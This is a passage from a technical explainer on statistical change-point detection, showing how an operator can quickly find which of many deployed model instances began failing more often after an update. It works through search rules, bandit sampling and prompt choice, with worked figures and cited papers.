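| Steps since the update | Probability that the top-ranked instance is the changed one | Cost of failures so far | Expected cost of a wrong rollback | Total |
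|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 58% | $80 | $419 | $499 |
| 100 | 85% | $100 | $150 | $250 |
| 120 | 96% | $120 | $42 | $162 |
| 140 | 99% | $140 | $11 | $151 |
| 160 | 99.7% | $160 | $3 | $163 |

At 80 steps the operator should wait, because another 60 steps cost $60 and save about $408. At 140 steps the operator should roll back the top-ranked instance, because more evidence could save at most $11.

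Real evidence arrives unevenly, so it is better to decide by the probability than by the number of steps. One more step raises a probability p by about 0.070 × p(1 − p). Once p is above one half, waiting is worthwhile as long as

$1,000 × 0.070 × p(1 − p) > $1,

which is true until p reaches about 98.6%. If the changed instance served ten times as many users, each step would cost $10 and the operator should act at about 83%. The same threshold applies if a mistake costs only $100, for example because the operator can send users to other instances instead of rolling back the suspect. The operator can then keep testing the suspect without exposing users to its failures.

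## Choosing which instances to query when not all can be watched

The rules for naming a changed instance used one score from each of the 200 instances at every step. An operator can afford that with a cheap test such as log probability tracking, which costs cents per endpoint a year, but not if a person or an expensive model has to judge each response. If the operator can score only one response per step, they have to choose an instance before each query and decide whether to raise an alarm after each score.

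Suppose one of the 200 instances changes as in the running example, and the operator tolerates one false alarm per million queries. If the operator queries the instances in rotation, each gives a score only once every 200 queries. A CUSUM needs about 197 scores from the changed instance, so the alarm comes after about 39,000 queries. Using the scores to choose which instance to query next detects the change much faster.

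### The search rule

The standard solution moves a single CUSUM from instance to instance:

1. List the instances in a fixed order. Start at the top with a total of zero.
2. Query the current instance and add the log-likelihood ratio of its score to the total.
3. If the total is zero or below, reset it to zero and move to the next instance, going back to the top after the last one.
4. If the total is above zero but below the threshold, query the same instance again.
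5. If the total reaches the threshold, raise an alarm and name the current instance.

A success on the first query of a visit takes the total to −0.111, so the operator moves on at once. This happens on 95% of visits to a healthy instance. A failure takes the total to 1.099, and the operator stays until about ten successes cancel it or further failures push the total to the threshold.

*Optimum Multi-Stream Sequential Change-Point Detection with Sampling Control* (Xu, Mei and Moustakides, 2021) proves that a threshold of ln γ gives this rule an average run length of at least γ queries, so 13.8 is enough here. The false-alarm argument for a single stream still works because, while nothing has changed, the probability ratio of the next score averages 1 whichever instance the operator queries.

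The idea goes back at least to Shiryaev's *On Discovering Disorder in a Manufacturing Process. I* (1963), which calculated the average delay in locating a target that is equally likely to appear in any of N directions. Xu and colleagues point out that his scheme was in effect a repeated CUSUM, although nobody yet knew that CUSUM was optimal.

### Searching for an instance that has already changed

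If users are already complaining, the operator may only have to find an instance that changed some time ago. Lai, Poor and colleagues (2011), in *Quickest Search Over Multiple Sequences*, study this problem for an unlimited supply of instances, each of which has changed with the same probability q, independently of the others. After each query, the operator can name the current instance, query it again or abandon it for good. The aim is to minimize

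P(wrong name) + c × (expected number of queries),

where c is the cost of a query.

The search rule is exactly optimal for this problem, unless the penalty per query is so high that guessing is better. Every new instance has probability q of having changed, so the operator should abandon the current instance as soon as its probability of having changed falls below q. This happens when the likelihood ratio for the visit falls below 1, which is when the CUSUM total falls below zero. The operator should identify the current instance as changed once that probability is high enough, which corresponds to the CUSUM total reaching a fixed threshold.

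Lai and colleagues also use Wald's identity to show that

expected queries = (average length of a visit) / (share of visits that end with a name).

Their result also covers a finite fleet, provided the operator discards an instance's earlier scores when returning to it. Discarding them makes little difference in the running example, because nearly every visit to a healthy instance lowers its lifetime evidence by the same 0.111. After a full round, the instances therefore rank almost as they did before.

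Dragalin's *A Simple and Effective Scanning Rule for a Multi-Channel System* (1996) allowed scanning to return to earlier channels. According to Lai and colleagues, Dragalin assumed that exactly one of a finite number of channels is abnormal and found the optimal solution for Brownian motion. Halme and Koivunen describe the same work as change detection and say its stay-or-move rule is asymptotically optimal under Pollak's criterion.

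These methods need the distribution of scores from a changed instance. *Universal Scheme for Optimal Search and Stop* (Nitinawarat and Veeravalli, 2014) proposes a search that uses only the distribution of scores from a healthy instance.

### Waiting for a change

An operator waiting for a future change can't permanently rule out any instance, because one that looked healthy yesterday may change today. Neither its scores from before the change nor the scores of other instances help detect it. The operator has to keep cycling through the fleet, perhaps for years, so false alarms should be limited by the average run length (the average number of observations before a false alarm) rather than by the probability of naming the wrong instance once.

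Xu and colleagues compare the search rule with an ordinary CUSUM that knows which instance will change and queries nothing else. No method can beat that CUSUM under Lorden's criterion. They prove that the search rule's worst-case delay exceeds it by at most

C × M,

where M is the number of instances and C does not depend on γ. The instances may have different baselines and different distributions after the change.

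The benchmark CUSUM's delay grows like ln γ / I, while the search rule's extra delay stays fixed, so the ratio of their delays tends to 1 as γ grows. Running a CUSUM on every instance, with a score from each at every step, also gives a delay within a constant of this benchmark. In this sense, the search rule matches full observation while using only one score in M. Once the total starts to climb on the changed instance, the rule sends every further query to that instance. Plain rotation still sends 199 of every 200 queries to the others, so it is M times slower however large γ is.

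In simulations with two, three and five streams, Xu and colleagues found that the gap in detection delay between the search rule and the benchmark stayed bounded as γ grew and was larger with more streams. With 200 instances, this gap makes up most of the search rule's delay.

### Where the queries go

The extra delay arises because the operator spends queries on healthy instances and because most visits to the changed instance end before it has failed often enough to be detected.

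By Wald's identity, the expected length of a visit to a healthy instance is the expected total at its end divided by the average change per query, −0.0507. The total ends at −0.111 if the first response is a success. If it is a failure, the total later ends only slightly below zero, at −0.025 on average. The expected length is therefore

(0.95 × 0.111 + 0.05 × 0.025) / 0.0507 ≈ 2.1 queries.

A change of measure, which converts probabilities for a healthy instance into those for a changed one, gives the chance that a visit to the changed instance is wasted. Any run of scores with total S is e^S times as probable after the change as before it. The probability that the total returns to zero or below on the changed instance is therefore the average of e^S over visits to a healthy one:

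0.95 × 0.895 + 0.05 × 0.975 ≈ 0.90.

On 85% of visits to the changed instance, it answers the first query correctly and the operator leaves at once, so only about one visit in ten leads to an alarm.

A successful visit takes 9.9 attempts on average, and in the worst case the operator goes through all 199 healthy instances before each of them:

199 × 2.1 × 9.9 ≈ 4,100 queries.

The queries on the changed instance add about 190, for a total of about 4,300. If the change comes at a random moment in a round, the average is about 4,100.

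| Method | Queries until the alarm | Time at 200 queries a day |
|---|---|---|
| CUSUM on the changed instance, known in advance | 197 | 1 day |
| Search rule | 4,300 | 22 days |
| Plain rotation | 39,000 | 197 days |

A simple formula gives nearly the same answer. When S is small, 1 − e^S is close to −S, so the length of a healthy visit divided by the chance of a successful one is close to 1/0.051, or 20 queries. This gives

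delay ≈ ln γ / D(f₁‖f₀) + (M − 1) / D(f₀‖f₁),

where D(f₁‖f₀) is the usual KL divergence of 0.070 and D(f₀‖f₁) is the divergence in the other direction, 0.051. The second term is the cost of the search. For the two terms to be equal, ln γ would have to be about 276, which means one false alarm in 10¹²⁰ queries. Xu and colleagues say that, if the fleet grows too, first-order optimality requires M to grow more slowly than ln γ. In the example M is 200 and ln γ is 13.8, so the theorem says little about the actual delay.

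The delay also varies a lot because the number of wasted visits varies. It exceeds about 12,000 queries one time in twenty. If a fault in one instance lasts four days and the operator makes 200 queries a day, the instance gets about two visits, and the chance that either leads to an alarm is less than 20%.

### Making the search faster

Lowering the threshold from the textbook value of 13.8 to the exact value of 10.4 would save only about 50 of the 4,300 queries and make false alarms thirty times as frequent, so the textbook threshold is the better choice here. It also makes the operator unlikely to name the wrong instance. Before the alarm, the operator makes about 2,000 visits to healthy instances, each with at most about one chance in ten million of reaching 13.8, so the probability of naming the wrong one is at most about 0.02%.

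Shortening the list of instances to search helps much more. If the operator has just updated ten instances, searching only those takes about 380 queries. To keep some watch on the other 190, the operator can alternate visits between the updated instances and the rest. The delay is then about 590 queries for an updated instance and 8,100 for any of the others. The false-alarm guarantee still holds, because it does not depend on the order of visits.

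An operator who can make several queries per step can divide the fleet into blocks and run a separate search in each. Xu and colleagues show that, with Q blocks, a threshold of ln γ + ln Q keeps the average run length at or above γ steps, and the search term is divided by Q. With ten blocks of 20 instances, detection would take about 620 steps instead of 4,300. The number of queries would rise from about 4,300 to 6,200, because the searches in the other nine blocks continue on healthy instances after one search has found the changed instance.

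The search is also shorter if several instances change. With ten changed instances spread evenly through the list, the operator reaches one after every 19 healthy ones, and the search term falls from about 4,100 queries to about 400.

### Bonuses for neglected instances

Another approach keeps a separate total for each instance and always queries the instance with the largest. Without adjustment, this is the same as the search rule, because all the other totals are zero. Xu and colleagues warn that it can be too greedy in a large fleet where several instances change. They describe an earlier proposal to add a small bonus Δ at every step to the total of each instance not queried, so that a neglected instance eventually has the largest total. Halme and Koivunen report that small positive values of Δ worked better in experiments than zero, but nobody has a rigorous analysis or a clear way to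 choose the value.

The bonus also removes the simple false-alarm guarantee, because totals rise without any evidence. In the running example, 199 idle totals gain Δ each per step, while the queried one loses about 0.051 on average. If Δ is above

0.051 / 199 ≈ 0.00026,

the totals of a healthy fleet keep rising until one of them causes a false alarm. An operator would have to keep Δ well below this limit and set the threshold by simulation.

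### Thompson sampling

A related problem is the multi-armed bandit, in which a gambler has to choose between the slot machine that has paid best so far and others that might pay more. In Thompson sampling, a popular solution, the gambler draws a random value from each machine's current probability distribution and plays the machine with the highest draw. A machine the gambler has seldom played has a wide distribution, so it sometimes gets a high draw.

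Zhang and Mei (2020), in *Bandit Change-Point Detection for Real-Time Monitoring High-Dimensional Data Under Sampling Control*, adapt this to change detection. The gambler wants the largest total reward, while the operator wants the shortest delay for a given rate of false alarms. Their method keeps two numbers for each instance, a Shiryaev-Roberts statistic R and a likelihood ratio L:

- If the operator queries the instance, R becomes (R + 1)Λ and L becomes LΛ.
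- If not, R becomes R + 1 and L stays the same.

At each step, the operator draws a random starting value r for each instance from a chosen distribution and queries the instance with the largest R + Lr. The method combines the instances' statistics to decide when to raise an alarm.

Treating a missing score as a probability ratio of 1 leads the operator to query the instances more or less in rotation while nothing fails. An idle instance's statistic gains 1 per step, while each success takes about a tenth off the statistic of the instance queried. If the starting values are zero and nothing fails, the statistics of 200 instances settle near 1,900, where one success cancels the gain from about 200 idle steps. A failure triples the statistic, and about ten successes are needed to bring it back, much as in the search rule.

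Unlike the bonus Δ, this update also preserves a false-alarm guarantee. On a healthy fleet, each R rises by 1 per step on average, whether or not the operator queries the instance. If all 200 statistics start at zero and the operator raises an alarm when their sum reaches 200 million, the average time to a false alarm is therefore at least one million steps.

Zhang and Mei assume independent streams and require the operator to specify the distribution after the change, usually the one for the smallest change worth detecting. They report good results in simulations and case studies, but Kartzman and colleagues object that their method has no proven limit on the detection delay.

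### Changes of unknown size

Kartzman and colleagues combine the choice of instance with the generalized likelihood ratio, which FOCuS computes efficiently, so the operator does not have to specify the new failure rate. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Find the instance with the largest GLR statistic and its estimated change point ν̂.
2. With probability ε = min{1, M / (t − ν̂)^(1/3)}, query an instance chosen at random.
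3. Otherwise, query the instance with the largest statistic.
4. Update that instance's statistic and raise an alarm if it reaches the threshold.

The longer the evidence favours the same change point, the lower the exploration rate ε becomes, so more queries go to the suspected instance. A constant ε would waste the same share of queries however long the search lasted. If scores lie between 0 and 1 but their distribution is unknown, the operator can replace each score X with 1 with probability X, and with 0 otherwise. This preserves the mean, so the version of the method for failures and successes still works, but the added randomness discards information.

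Unlike some earlier methods, the proof requires neither a minimum size of change nor a finite list of possible changes. But it shows only approximate first-order optimality, and only for a change at the very start. It also uses CUSUM's estimate of the change point as an approximation to the GLR's.

The exploration schedule is far too slow for the running example. With M = 200 instances, ε stays at 1, and every query goes to a random instance, until t − ν̂ reaches 200³, or 8 million queries. The method is therefore about as slow as plain rotation, and the alarm for a rise to 15% comes long before ε starts to fall. With ten instances, ε starts to fall after 1,000 queries.

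The simulations are consistent with this. With a threshold of ln 3,000, the delay grew in proportion to the number of streams as that number rose from 10 to 1,000. In tests with ten streams and a change in failure rate from 40% to 60%, the delay fell from 1.85 to 1.32 times the theoretical minimum as the threshold rose from 1,000 to 10,000. The threshold in the running example is only 13.8. The tests therefore confirm that the ratio approaches 1, but not that it is near 1 at any threshold an operator would use.

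For a fleet of 200, a simple alternative is to use the search rule with log-likelihood ratios for the smallest rise that matters. If that is a rise to 8%, the rule would detect it in about 30,000 queries and would detect a rise to 15% in about 7,000. That is 60% more queries than if the rule were tuned to 15%, but less than a fifth of the number needed with random queries.

### Instances that have to be queried together

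Some changes can't be detected by querying a single instance. Suppose an update gives two agents the same faulty tool. Each might still fail on 5% of requests, but they now tend to fail on the same ones. The operator can detect this only by sending both the same requests.

Chaudhuri, Fellouris and Tajer (2024), in *Round Robin Active Sequential Change Detection for Dependent Multi-Channel Data*, extend the search rule to such cases. The operator chooses a list of units, each a group of m instances, and queries all the instances in a unit at once. The total uses the likelihood ratio of their joint scores. As before, the operator stays with a unit while the total is positive, moves to the next unit when it is not, and raises an alarm when it reaches ln γ. Scores from different instances may depend on one another within a step, but they must be independent from one step to the next.

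The false-alarm guarantee always holds. Chaudhuri and colleagues prove first-order optimality under three further conditions: the operator knows every unit's distribution after the change, the change affects either one unit or several equally strongly, and the list includes the group of m instances that the change affects most. When each unit is a single instance, the search rule therefore remains first-order optimal no matter how many instances change, provided they change in the same way. This optimality is relative to other methods that make m queries per step, not to full observation.

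If an instance could change in several ways, the method averages the response distributions that those changes would produce. When responses are recorded as failures or successes, this slows the detection of small rises in the failure rate. For example, averaging possible failure rates of 8% and 15% gives 11.5%. On a single instance that the operator queries at every step, a CUSUM tuned to 11.5% needs about 2,700 responses to detect a rise to 8%, compared with about 1,710 for one tuned to 8%.

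The length of the candidate list matters as much for pairs as for single instances. A fleet of 200 instances has 19,900 possible pairs, so searching them all would take about 200 times as long as searching 100 pairs that share a tool or document store.

### Choosing prompts as well as instances

An operator who sends test prompts can choose the prompt as well as the instance. Veeravalli, Fellouris and Moustakides (2023), in *Quickest Change Detection with Controlled Sensing*, provide a theory general enough for this. At each step the observer picks one of finitely many actions, which here would be pairs of an instance and a type of prompt. The change is one of finitely many possibilities, θ, and each action a has its own divergence I(a, θ) for each of them. The procedure uses the w most recent scores:

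1. For the first w steps, choose actions at random.
2. After that, estimate θ as the possibility that best fits the last w scores.
3. Choose the action with the largest divergence for that estimate, except at a few scheduled steps when the choice is random.
4. Add the log-likelihood ratio of the new score, calculated for the estimated θ, to a CUSUM total, and raise an alarm at the threshold.

The window keeps old healthy scores from biasing the estimate. The random steps are there because the action that looks best may be unable to distinguish the true change from another. For example, querying instance 1 can't show whether the change is in instance 2 or instance 3. Every possible change must be visible through at least one action, and for any two changes, there must be at least one action that distinguishes them.

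Veeravalli and colleagues prove that no method can have a worst-case delay much shorter than ln γ divided by the largest of the divergences I(a, θ), and that their procedure reaches this limit to first order. The procedure reaches it only if the random steps become a negligible share of the total, since a constant share ε generally lengthens the delay by a factor of about 1/(1 − ε). Veeravalli and colleagues criticize an earlier method of this kind because its proven delay is more than 160 times its lower bound.

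In a large fleet, the estimate itself would direct most of the search. A success makes an instance look less likely to have changed than those with no score in the window, so the next query goes to another instance. This procedure therefore needs about as much searching as the simpler rule, and first-order optimality does not reflect that searching in either case.

Choosing the right prompts can reduce that cost a great deal. Suppose the operator has ten types of prompt, and a fault makes one instance fail on 50% of prompts of one type, instead of 5%, while the other nine types are unaffected. With the search rule tuned to the correct change in each case, the delays are:

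| What the operator searches | Failure rate after the change | Queries until the alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 200 instances, with random prompts | 9.5% | 15,000 |
| 2,000 pairs of instance and prompt type | 50% for the affected pair | 5,500 |
| 200 instances, with the affected type only | 50% | 560 |

Searching ten times as many pairs is still almost three times as fast as using random prompts, because the affected pair gives much stronger evidence. If the operator can guess which prompt type an update is likely to affect, the search is another ten times as fast. Searching pairs separately is slow to detect a fault that affects all prompts slightly, but an operator can split the queries between both searches.

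The false-alarm guarantee carries over to prompts if the operator chooses each pair using only earlier scores, knows the healthy failure rate for every pair, and collects scores that are independent of one another. Independence rules out repeating the same prompt, because a healthy instance may fail on it every time, and thirteen repetitions would bring the running example's total to the threshold. Each type should therefore contain many different prompts, and the operator should draw a new one for every query and send it in a new conversation.

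First-order optimality also carries over, since a pair can replace an instance in Xu and colleagues' theorem, but the constant in the extra delay now multiplies the number of pairs. The theorems measure delay in queries, not money. If some scores cost more than others, comparing the divergence per dollar is reasonable but unproven. For example, the error-prone judge described earlier provides about half as much information per response as a perfect one, so it is worth using if it costs less than half as much.
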